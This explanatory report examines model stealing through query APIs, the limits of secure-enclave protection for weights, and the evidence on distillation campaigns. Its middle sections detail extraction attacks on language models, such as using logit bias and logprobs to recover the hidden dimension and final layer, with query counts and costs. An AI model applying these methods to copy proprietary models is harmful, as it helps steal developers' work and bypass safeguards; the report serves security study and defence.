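# Model stealing through query interfaces and the limits of hardware protection for AI model weights

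## What a secure enclave protects and what it leaves open

Model stealing is the copying of part or all of an AI model using only queries and the model's answers. A secure enclave, one of the main hardware defences for AI models, hides a model's weights from everyone with access to the machine it runs on, but any customer can still query the model and read its answers. Few people dispute that this leaves a gap, but there is disagreement about how much of a model a determined customer can copy this way.

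### Weights, tokens and logits

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion of them. Almost all of the expense of a model is in producing its weights, so anyone who steals the file avoids that expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

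Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a model reads and writes; three English words come to about four tokens. To choose the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The logarithm of pᵢ is the token's logprob. The system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

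Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send prompts to an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Some APIs also return logprobs, and some let customers train the model further on their own data.

### How an enclave serves a model

Encryption protects files on a disk and data on a network, but it can't protect model weights while they are in use, because the chip has to multiply the unencrypted weights by the unencrypted inputs. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during use by running the calculation inside a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a part of the machine whose memory the hardware hides even from the operating system. The enclave disables debugging tools and can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code running inside.

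*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a reference design for serving AI models. The design involves three parties: the owner of the model, the cloud provider whose machines run it, and the customer.

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in a key management service, a separate system that releases keys only under a fixed policy.
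2. The cloud provider starts an enclave. The program inside is a generic loader that can fetch, decrypt and run a model. It contains no secrets, and all three parties may inspect its source code.
3. The hardware computes cryptographic fingerprints of that program and of the software beneath it, and signs them. The enclave attaches a public key that it has just made and sends the signed attestation to the key management service.
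4. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones its policy allows. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights under the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can open the reply.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and loads the model.
6. The customer's software checks an attestation too, then encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The model computes an answer, and the enclave sends it out, again encrypted, through the one channel that connects it to the rest of the machine.

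The first five steps happen when the service starts. The last repeats with every request.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are physically separate from the main processor, so the protected zone must extend across the connection between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In the older one, the main processor puts encrypted data in a shared area of memory that anyone on the machine can read, and the GPU copies the data and decrypts it internally. In the newer one, the link encrypts everything that crosses it, provided both chips support the feature.

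If all this works, an administrator with full control of the server sees only encrypted data, and so does an attacker who copies the storage bucket.

### Why the answer is a leak

The protection stops at the answer, and it has to, since nobody would pay for a model whose answers stayed inside. Yet the answer depends on the weights. A toy case shows what follows. Take a model with three weights that multiplies each by an input and adds up the results:

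y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Suppose a flawless enclave holds a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ from the input (x₁, x₂, x₃). A customer who sends (1, 0, 0) receives w₁, and two more queries, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), give w₂ and w₃. The customer now has the entire model, although the enclave's memory never leaked.

A real language model is much more complicated than this. Its many layers do more than add numbers, and the customer sends text instead of freely chosen numbers. But as RAND puts it, the answer to each query still carries information about the weights that helped produce it. Cryptographers have faced this problem before. COMP-128-1, the original algorithm for authenticating phones on the GSM mobile network, relied on a secret key that its designers meant to be unrecoverable, but attackers recovered it by running the algorithm repeatedly.

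The severity of the leak depends on what the interface returns. RAND gives the extreme example of a function that returns the weight at a given position. Enough calls to this function would reveal the whole model, even though each call reveals almost nothing. An ordinary chat API reveals far less per call. Even so, RAND's strictest rule for code inside an enclave, which forbids it to output the weights or their key, has to make an exception for the model's response.

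An attacker can use the model's responses to queries to compute some of its weights, which is called parameter extraction, or to train a second model that gains some of the same abilities, which is called distillation. The second model's weights need not match the original's.

### The attacker in the threat models

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The owner, the cloud provider and the customer each treat the other two as possible thieves. The listed risks include flaws in the chip's isolation, side channels (signals such as timing or cache behaviour that reveal what a chip is doing), forged attestations, a misconfigured key policy, and a retired enclave that has a known bug but can still request keys. They also include a thief who copies the encrypted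 file today and waits for a way to decrypt it.

The same white paper requires "defenses against efforts to reverse-engineer and extract the model weights" from the deployed model, but its list of risks does not include a customer who sends ordinary queries and studies the replies. The closest entry is a malformed input that exploits a bug in the enclave's program to run hostile code there. Better code prevents that attack, but it does not stop a customer from studying correct answers to well-formed queries.

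The omission is understandable because the white paper takes its general threat model from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. The consortium aims to stop anyone who owns, operates or has hacked a platform from reading what is inside the enclave. Someone stealing a model through its API can do so with a paid account and no control over the platform, and the threat model leaves out that kind of attacker.

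NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* has the same gap, which is easier to see because the document lists both what the system protects against and what it does not. The system protects against administrators reading memory, attackers pulling unencrypted weights off a disk and theft of keys. It does not protect against vulnerable code inside the enclave, compromised key administrators, side channels, physical attack or denial of service. Extraction and distillation through ordinary queries are on neither list. NVIDIA does not trust end users with the model's internals, but it trusts them to supply "authorized inputs". A customer who distils a model breaks that trust with queries that the enclave would not detect as an attack.

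### How large a loss?

Whether any of this matters depends on what a patient customer can extract through queries. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes the most pessimistic view. American companies have spent heavily to stop insiders and hackers from taking their weights, but CNAS argues that distillation circumvents those defences because it needs no access to the weights.

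The argument is strong because a rival wants the model's abilities, and stealing the weights is only one way to get them. The rival can target a particular skill, such as software engineering, by choosing the prompts. The victim's hardware generates the answers, which suits Chinese developers who are short of chips. Once one developer has trained these abilities into its own model, others can distil from that model. An enclave doesn't prevent any of this. CNAS also has reason to think that rivals are trying, since Anthropic has attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies.

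Confidential computing may make distillers harder to catch. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises customers not to share their prompts and outputs with the companies that made the models, which may keep those companies from noticing distillation on Amazon's servers. An enclave that encrypts prompts end to end enforces this privacy in hardware, so only the customer sees the pattern of questions unless the model's owner builds monitoring into the enclave's code.

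Distillation bypasses weight security by definition. The claim that it transfers enough ability to amount to a strategic loss is empirical and less well supported. CNAS concedes that measuring this directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, using inputs that no outside analyst has.

It is hard to find anyone who weighs the two losses against each other and argues the opposing view, that stolen weights are a far larger loss than anything that leaves through the API. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, write that a frontier model's weight file gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", which the thief can run and fine-tune with no further research. However, they are comparing weights with stolen research techniques, which they consider in some respects more valuable.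 Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, comes closer to the opposing view. He objects to calling distillation theft, because the distiller downloads no weights and the model remains a black box. He also doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes, and notes that DeepSeek, which has by far the fewest reported exchanges of the three companies, makes some of China's most powerful models. But he is writing about law and policy, and he does not rank the losses by size.

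A thief with the weights has an exact copy of the model, including abilities that no one thought to ask about. RAND counts only two further requirements for abusing it "without restrictions or monitoring": computing power to run it and knowledge of the model's architecture, some of which the thief might infer from the weights. The thief can retrain the copy to drop its refusals, and the developer can never recall it. A customer with an account is in a much weaker position, paying for answers one at a time from a model that still has its safeguards, and the provider can close the account at any time. To get anything lasting, the customer must train another model on the answers, which requires a base model, chips and engineers, and produces an approximation.

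This argument works well for query access but is weaker for distillation. The maker of a distilled model can also run it unmonitored, with whatever safeguards they choose, and this freedom from monitoring is what makes stolen weights so alarming. The remaining differences are how closely the distilled model matches the original and how much it cost to make. If distilled models come close to their originals, stealing the weights only saves the thief money. If they fall well short, an enclave that prevents weight theft prevents most of the damage, and CNAS's point about circumvention, though correct, matters less.

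RAND takes an intermediate position. It interviewed more than thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They disagreed about a good deal, including how many employees should have access to the weights, but there was "overwhelming agreement" that confidential computing was the strategic next step. In mid-2024, however, the technology for GPUs was not ready for production and did not resist physical attack. RAND therefore recommends it starting at the fourth of its five security levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state-backed hackers. RAND specifies that the enclave must generate and keep its own encryption key and run only signed code that auditors have approved in advance.

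Yet the same report lists extraction and distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, and warns that different kinds of attack are often independent paths. A company can guard its main copy of the weights perfectly and still lose them through a forgotten backup. According to RAND, a weakness to extraction or distillation can have the same result, and extra spending on defense against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. By this reasoning, an enclave is well worth having but does not reduce the risk of theft through queries.

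In the design RAND proposes for its highest security level, the weights would stay permanently inside tamper-proof hardware that can only run and fine-tune the model. RAND also wants the fine-tuning options kept narrow enough that an attacker could not extract the weights even with all the requests the device is expected to serve in its lifetime. This requirement sets a limit on total leakage, which makes sense only if someone can estimate how much each answer reveals about the weights.

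So the disagreement comes down to three questions, all of them open to evidence:

1. How much of the weights can queries reveal? RAND's experts gave answers that ran from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers have already recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access, which rules out zero and says little about the rest.
2. How much of a model's capability can a rival copy by training on its outputs? CNAS's alarm depends on a high answer, and the belief that stolen weights are much the worse loss depends on a low one.
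3. Can defences at the API, such as limits on the rate of queries or on what each answer contains, reduce either loss without spoiling the service for everyone else?

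## How much of the weights queries can recover

The first models to be stolen were simple enough to copy by solving equations. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that prediction APIs revealed enough to build close copies of several kinds of model, as Hasan and Vassilev recount in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026). Copying a linear model like the three-weight example above takes only one well-chosen query per weight. Between 2019 and 2023 several groups extracted small neural networks built from ReLU units, which output the sum of their weighted inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an attacker changes the input in tiny steps, the network's output changes at a steady rate until a unit switches on or off, and then the rate jumps. The size of the jump in each input direction gives that unit's weights, up to a common scale. By 2023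 a team including the cryptographer Adi Shamir had applied this approach to a network of about 1.2 million weights.

None of these attacks worked on language models. Customers send a language model discrete tokens, so they cannot change the input in the tiny steps the attacks need. Most language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, which leaves no sudden jumps to find, and they contain attention and normalisation layers that the attacks could not handle. They are also far larger, and their APIs return numbers with limited precision.

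### Recovering the last layer

The ReLU attacks started at the input and worked forwards. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started at the output instead. Most of a language model is a deep stack of layers that turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p), known as the hidden state. The number h is the hidden dimension, or width, of the model. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get the logits:

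z = W · g(p)

W has l rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and h columns, where h is the hidden dimension and is much smaller than l. In Meta's original LLaMA models, for instance, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192. The model therefore computes the l numbers in each response from only h numbers, which leaves a pattern in the responses.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens and h = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden state (a, b) then gives the logits (a, b, a + b). The customer sees only the logits, and the third is always the sum of the first two. If three prompts return (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 4) and (5, 5, 10), the last response is twice the first plus the second, so it adds no new direction, and neither will any later response. The responses have three entries but only two independent directions, which reveals that h = 2.

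The attack on a real model does the same with bigger numbers:

1. Send more than h random prompts and record the full list of logits for each.
2. Stack the lists into one large matrix, Q.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each one a size, its singular value.
4. Count the directions with a substantial size. The count, known as the rank of Q, equals h.

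Computers round their numbers, so the leftover singular values are tiny instead of exactly zero. The researchers therefore look for the place where one singular value is many times larger than the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of substantial values grew with each query until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. The researchers tested six open models and got the hidden dimension right to within one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but came out at 757 because the model uses only 757 at ordinary precision.

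The same decomposition also gives the customer the matrix W itself, but multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. In the toy case, placing the first two responses side by side as columns gives a table with rows (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 4). This table equals W · G, where G is the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). The columns of G are the two hidden states, which the customer does not know.

More queries cannot fully remove the scrambling, because every logit would stay the same if the model's owner replaced W with W · G and adjusted the earlier layers to produce G⁻¹ · g(p). With normalisation layers, this works only when G is a rotation. For a real model, the missing information is a small share of the layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 1,024, W has about 51 million entries and G has about one million.

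### Getting logits out of an API that hides them

No production API that the researchers knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens by up to 100. The researchers could recover all the logits by combining these two features.

Let R be the most likely token for some prompt, and let i be a token too unlikely to make the top five. The attacker adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it onto the list, and reads off both logprobs. A logprob is the logit minus the logarithm of the sum in the probability formula. Call that logarithm S. It depends on the bias, but it is the same for every token in the response:

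y_i = z_i + B − S

y_R = z_R − S

Subtracting the first line from the second removes S:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the wrong sign on B. If z_R is 10, z_i is 3 and B is 20, the biased logit is 23 and y_R − y_i is −13. Adding B gives the correct gap of 7, while subtracting it gives −33. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) has the correct sign.

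The attacker learns only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attack still works because it can set one logit, z_R, to zero.

One query can push four tokens into the top five beside R, so it reveals four gaps. OpenAI's ada model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each prompt takes about 12,500 queries. The full matrix needs at least 1,024 prompts, or about 13 million queries, and the reported bound is 20 million. Recovering only the hidden dimension takes far fewer queries, since the attacker needs only slightly more than h logits from each prompt instead of all 50,000. The team also got more from each query by using the bias to make the model repeat one token and reading the logprobs at every step.

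An API that hides logprobs still leaks logits if it lets users set a bias on tokens. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. By testing many tokens at once, the researchers reduced the number of queries to 3.7 per logit, compared with a quarter of a query per logit when the API returns the top five logprobs.

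### What the attack got from OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave permission for the experiments in advance and confirmed the results afterwards. The team extracted the complete last layer of two models, ada and babbage, and chose not to extract it from the other three to protect their weights.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
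| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To measure accuracy, the researchers chose the matrix G that best aligned the stolen matrix with the real one and computed the average error, which was below 0.0007. By comparison, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 0.02 on the open models. The responses from ada and babbage also showed which of two common normalisation methods the models used.

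This was the first public extraction of exact weights from a deployed transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. It meant that companies could no longer assume an API hides all of a model's weights.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. The share shrinks as models get deeper. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending the attack beyond one layer, and they did not expect anyone to steal a whole production model this way. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had extracted. An exception is when a company trains only a private final layer on top of a public model, because that layer then contains all the secret weights. Researchers had extracted layers of this kind in 2021.

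The experts RAND interviewed who called extraction "very easy" and those who called it "obviously infeasible" may have had different targets in mind. Extracting the last layer of ada cost $4, so "very easy" is about right for that target, but nobody has shown a way to extract a whole frontier model. RAND calculated its feasibility scores by roughly averaging the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. An average of such opposite answers is a poor guide to how feasible either kind of extraction is.

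### Attempts to finish the layer

Finlayson and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, discovered the same leak independently and tested it on another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. From nearly 6,000 responses, they estimated a hidden dimension between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, since designers tend to choose powers of two and corrupted responses can only raise the estimate. Known models with that hidden dimension have around 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably did too, unless it used only part of its weights for each token. Their guess of 4,096 is less certain than the measurement, because OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

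"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" focuses more on how the leak could help customers. Each model's logits lie in their own subspace, so a full set of logits works as a signature. It was precise enough to distinguish successive training checkpoints of the same open model, and a customer could use it to catch a provider swapping models without notice. The paper also argues that knowing the hidden dimension, h, would not help a competitor build a better model. That seems right, but the method also makes later theft easier, because once someone has mapped the subspace, h logits are enough to work out all the others in any new response.

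The next target was the unknown matrix G. Modern models rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, which places every hidden state on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and an attacker who works out the ellipsoid's exact shape can narrow G down from any invertible matrix to a rotation. Queries can't narrow it further, because rotating W and counter-rotating the hidden states leaves every logit unchanged.

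Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated the queries, money and computing time needed to recover a model's ellipsoid. For a model of width h, this takes about h²/2 responses, each requiring on the order of h queries, so the number of queries grows slightly faster than h³. At September 2025 prices, the queries would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a hypothetical model with the width of a 70-billion-weight Llama and the prices of GPT-4 Turbo, they would cost more than $16 million. Computing time grows faster, with h⁶, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. They recovered the ellipsoid of a model with one million weights and extrapolated that a 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years, but they warn that the extrapolation is rough and that a faster algorithm may exist.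 They noted that OpenAI was by then the only major provider still offering logprobs, and only for a few models.

A more recent attack needs no logprobs. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recover the absolute size of the logits, the one thing about them that earlier methods could not recover. Logits of (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give identical probabilities, but rounding can distinguish them because the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the standard 32-bit format double at 32. Suppose an attacker adds 2 to the first logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second. The pair that started at 30 and 28 lands on 32, where the small excess is rounded away and the tokens tie. The other pair lands just under 32, where the gaps are small enough to preserve the excess, so the second token is chosen. Repeated tests like this recover a pair of logits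 exactly in at most 52 queries, using only the identity of the chosen token.

The method worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for serving models. It assumes that the model always picks the top token and that its scores don't vary between identical queries, which commercial APIs do not always guarantee. Chen and Gong also extracted the whole last layer of a small model, 512 tokens by 64 dimensions, up to an unknown G. They did this from token choices alone, which matters more for security than the piece of W that they add to the earlier attacks. That piece shifts all logits equally, so it has almost no effect on what the model writes.

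### Below the last layer

An attacker who has W · G can use any full set of logits to recover the hidden state multiplied by G⁻¹. The hidden state is the output of the rest of the model, so the obvious next step would be to work backwards through the layers that produced it.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the attack stops at one layer because the outputs do not contain the information needed to go further. He built a toy network in which the hidden states entering a layer filled only 8 of 64 available dimensions. Because weights acting on the other 56 dimensions had no effect, he could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without altering any output beyond rounding error, and no set of queries could recover them.

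The argument is correct for exact weights, but it offers a model's owner limited reassurance because a thief does not need them. Any set of weights that produces the same outputs would do, and having many such sets does not make one harder to find. The toy example also assumes that the inputs occupy a small part of the available space, and how far this holds inside a large model is an open question.

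Other researchers have shown that the inner parts of a transformer are recoverable if the attacker can query them directly. A transformer alternates between attention, which combines information from different tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, give a procedure for a single attention head, the basic unit of attention, that takes vectors of d numbers as input:

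1. Send one vector at a time. With nothing else to attend to, the head simply multiplies the vector by its output weights, so d queries reveal them all.
2. Send two vectors at a time. The output now shows how the head divides its attention between them, and inverting a simple formula turns each answer into one linear equation in the remaining weights.
3. Solve the equations. There are d² unknowns, so about d² queries are enough.

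For d = 4,096 that is about 17 million queries, roughly the scale of the attack on ada. Real models use many heads in parallel. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that with multiple heads, different weights can give exactly the same outputs, so recovery needs further assumptions. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), a later paper, addresses the multi-head case.

Queries have also recovered weights from feed-forward blocks. Hasan and Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the curvature of smooth functions, which have no sudden jumps to detect. With 8,193 queries to one block of a small image classifier, they recovered the directions of the block's hidden weights with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They then used more queries to fit the block's other weights and put the copy into the original classifier, which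 gave the same answer as before more than 92% of the time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) applies a related idea to a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The first stage of that attack takes 9.4 million queries for a single block.

All three attacks require the attacker to feed chosen numbers straight into one component and read the raw numbers that come out. An ordinary API allows neither, because the customer's tokens pass through every earlier layer before they reach the component, and its output passes through every later layer before the customer sees a result. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that the access they need could arise where a service splits a model across machines. A hardware enclave that holds the whole model keeps those intermediate numbers hidden, while a design that runs some layers outside the enclave might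 expose them.

The limit for an ordinary API is about where it was in 2024. If the API still offers a setting such as logit bias, an attacker can recover the hidden dimension, some details of the architecture and the last layer up to an unknown matrix. *From Models to Services* (2026), a November survey of the security of models served through APIs, still relies on the 2024 results from Carlini's and Finlayson's teams to describe this kind of leak. Nobody has published an attack that recovers more, but no proof rules one out for realistic models.

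An attacker may also be able to copy what a model does without finding its weights. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that the low-rank pattern Carlini's team exploited in single tokens extends approximately to whole responses. They could generate a reply to one prompt by combining the model's logits on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they proved that an attacker with access to logits can efficiently learn any model in which this pattern is strong enough.

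Real models fall well short of that condition. In the model they measured, the approximation's error shrank so slowly that halving it would take about a thousand times as many dimensions, if the trend held. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a tiny model trained on children's stories, produced garbled text, such as a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". For a thief who wants a model's abilities rather than its weights, distillation is cheaper and can work from ordinary text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, recovered far more of a small model's mathematical skill from its written answers than from its logits.

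## How much capability can be copied by training on outputs

Distillation originally meant something narrower than it does now. The 2015 method that gave it the name trained a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigned to every possible output. Customers of a closed model cannot do this because its API does not return those probabilities in full. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that the word now mostly refers to training on synthetic data. A developer collects a stronger model's written answers and trains its own model to predict them, token by token.

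### Four uses of another model's outputs

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a collection that includes much of the public internet. In post-training, the developer gives it good solutions to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), then sets it problems and rewards successful attempts (reinforcement learning). CNAS describes four ways to use a stronger model's outputs in this process.

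1. **Synthetic data.** The teacher writes tasks, scenarios and worked answers, which the developer adds to the training set. This can transfer knowledge and skill in whatever subjects the developer asks about.
2. **Chains of thought.** The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student almost nothing about how to find it. A chain of thought includes the intermediate steps, so it can transfer a method.
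3. **Data cleaning.** The teacher reads the developer's own data and picks out duplicates, junk and subtle errors of reasoning. The student gains from the teacher's judgement even if it never trains on a sentence the teacher wrote.
4. **Grading.** The teacher scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Checking a sum takes no great ability, but checking that a large program still works after translation into another programming language does. Grading transfers a standard of quality, while the student has to find the solutions itself.

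The four uses help one another. For example, a student model trained on good examples can solve more problems during reinforcement learning, so it has more successes to learn from.

### The case that the loss is large

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The last column of the table applies his assumption to each company separately.

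| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts targeted | Tokens (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use by AI agents | 130–325 billion |

CNAS compares the total with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for all the supervised fine-tuning of its reasoning model, R1. The companies also seem to have cared about which model they were copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

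Other American companies have made similar reports. According to Fox News, Google described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models and blamed private companies and state-aligned actors. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted in April that OpenAI had also accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation. Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, attributing 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to Alibaba in a letter reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. At Lambert's rate, that would be another 290 billion to 720 billion tokens.

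The American government has drawn the strongest conclusion. In a joint advisory from September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named those four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and said it shortened their timelines and cut their costs. They also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

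Evidence from China suggests that training on US models' outputs is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays once for the answer to a hard question and can keep training on it.

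### What the volumes do not prove

The advisory cites the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is important. But a company can put a lot of effort into something that helps only a little.

The comparison with R1 is also overstated. CNAS writes that even a third of the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude", but a third of Lambert's total is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens. That is eight to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, or about one order of magnitude. The companies also took unequal shares, and DeepSeek's own exchanges come to less than R1's fine-tuning set. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

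CNAS argues more convincingly that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to keep distilling if it weren't worth the cost. That is probably right, but it implies only that the benefit exceeds a fairly small cost. At $15 per million output tokens, the list price of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, while CNAS puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions. Distillation could easily be worth its price without being the main source of a model's capabilities.

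Benchmark results don't establish how much capability Chinese models gained through distillation. These models come closer to American ones in software engineering than in abstract puzzles, as would be expected if they had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract. CNAS concedes that the pattern fits equally well if Chinese companies used their limited computing power on the most profitable skills. Separating the two explanations would require a controlled experiment that outside analysts cannot run.

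The advisory's account of DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 is based. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the twelve, to March 2025. Grok 4 came out in July, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, after the period the advisory describes. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", whose identity is unclear, were available in time to train either model.

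DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant the updated versions. But most of the list cannot explain the original R1, whose apparently low cost caused the alarm. The list also omits o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was available before R1 and would have been the obvious model to distill. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning for R1, and the release dates are consistent with that accusation. DeepSeek may still have used distillation, but the advisory's errors make it poor evidence about R1 and are a reason to treat its other details with caution.

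The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing. Fable 5 was out by mid-June, so Moonshot could have added some of its data late in training, but there was little time for that data to make much difference.

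None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry had earlier denied that Chinese companies distil American models, while calling distillation common in both countries, according to a summary accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Chinese papers Reuters found, which openly describe training on OpenAI's outputs. Two people familiar with Chinese developers gave Reuters a more plausible reply, saying that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms,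 data and model design.

### Why some researchers expect a smaller effect

Lambert accepts that some Chinese companies abuse American APIs, but he argues in *The distillation panic* that critics wrongly blame the training technique instead of the way those companies got access. Distillation is standard practice. His own institute's Olmo models rely on it, as do Nvidia's Nemotron models, which were distilled largely from Chinese ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

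Lambert also gives an example in which it is hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from another model. A developer uses a GPT model to produce training data for a small program that converts PDFs to clean text, then uses the program to convert a huge number of documents and trains a new model on them. It is not obvious whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

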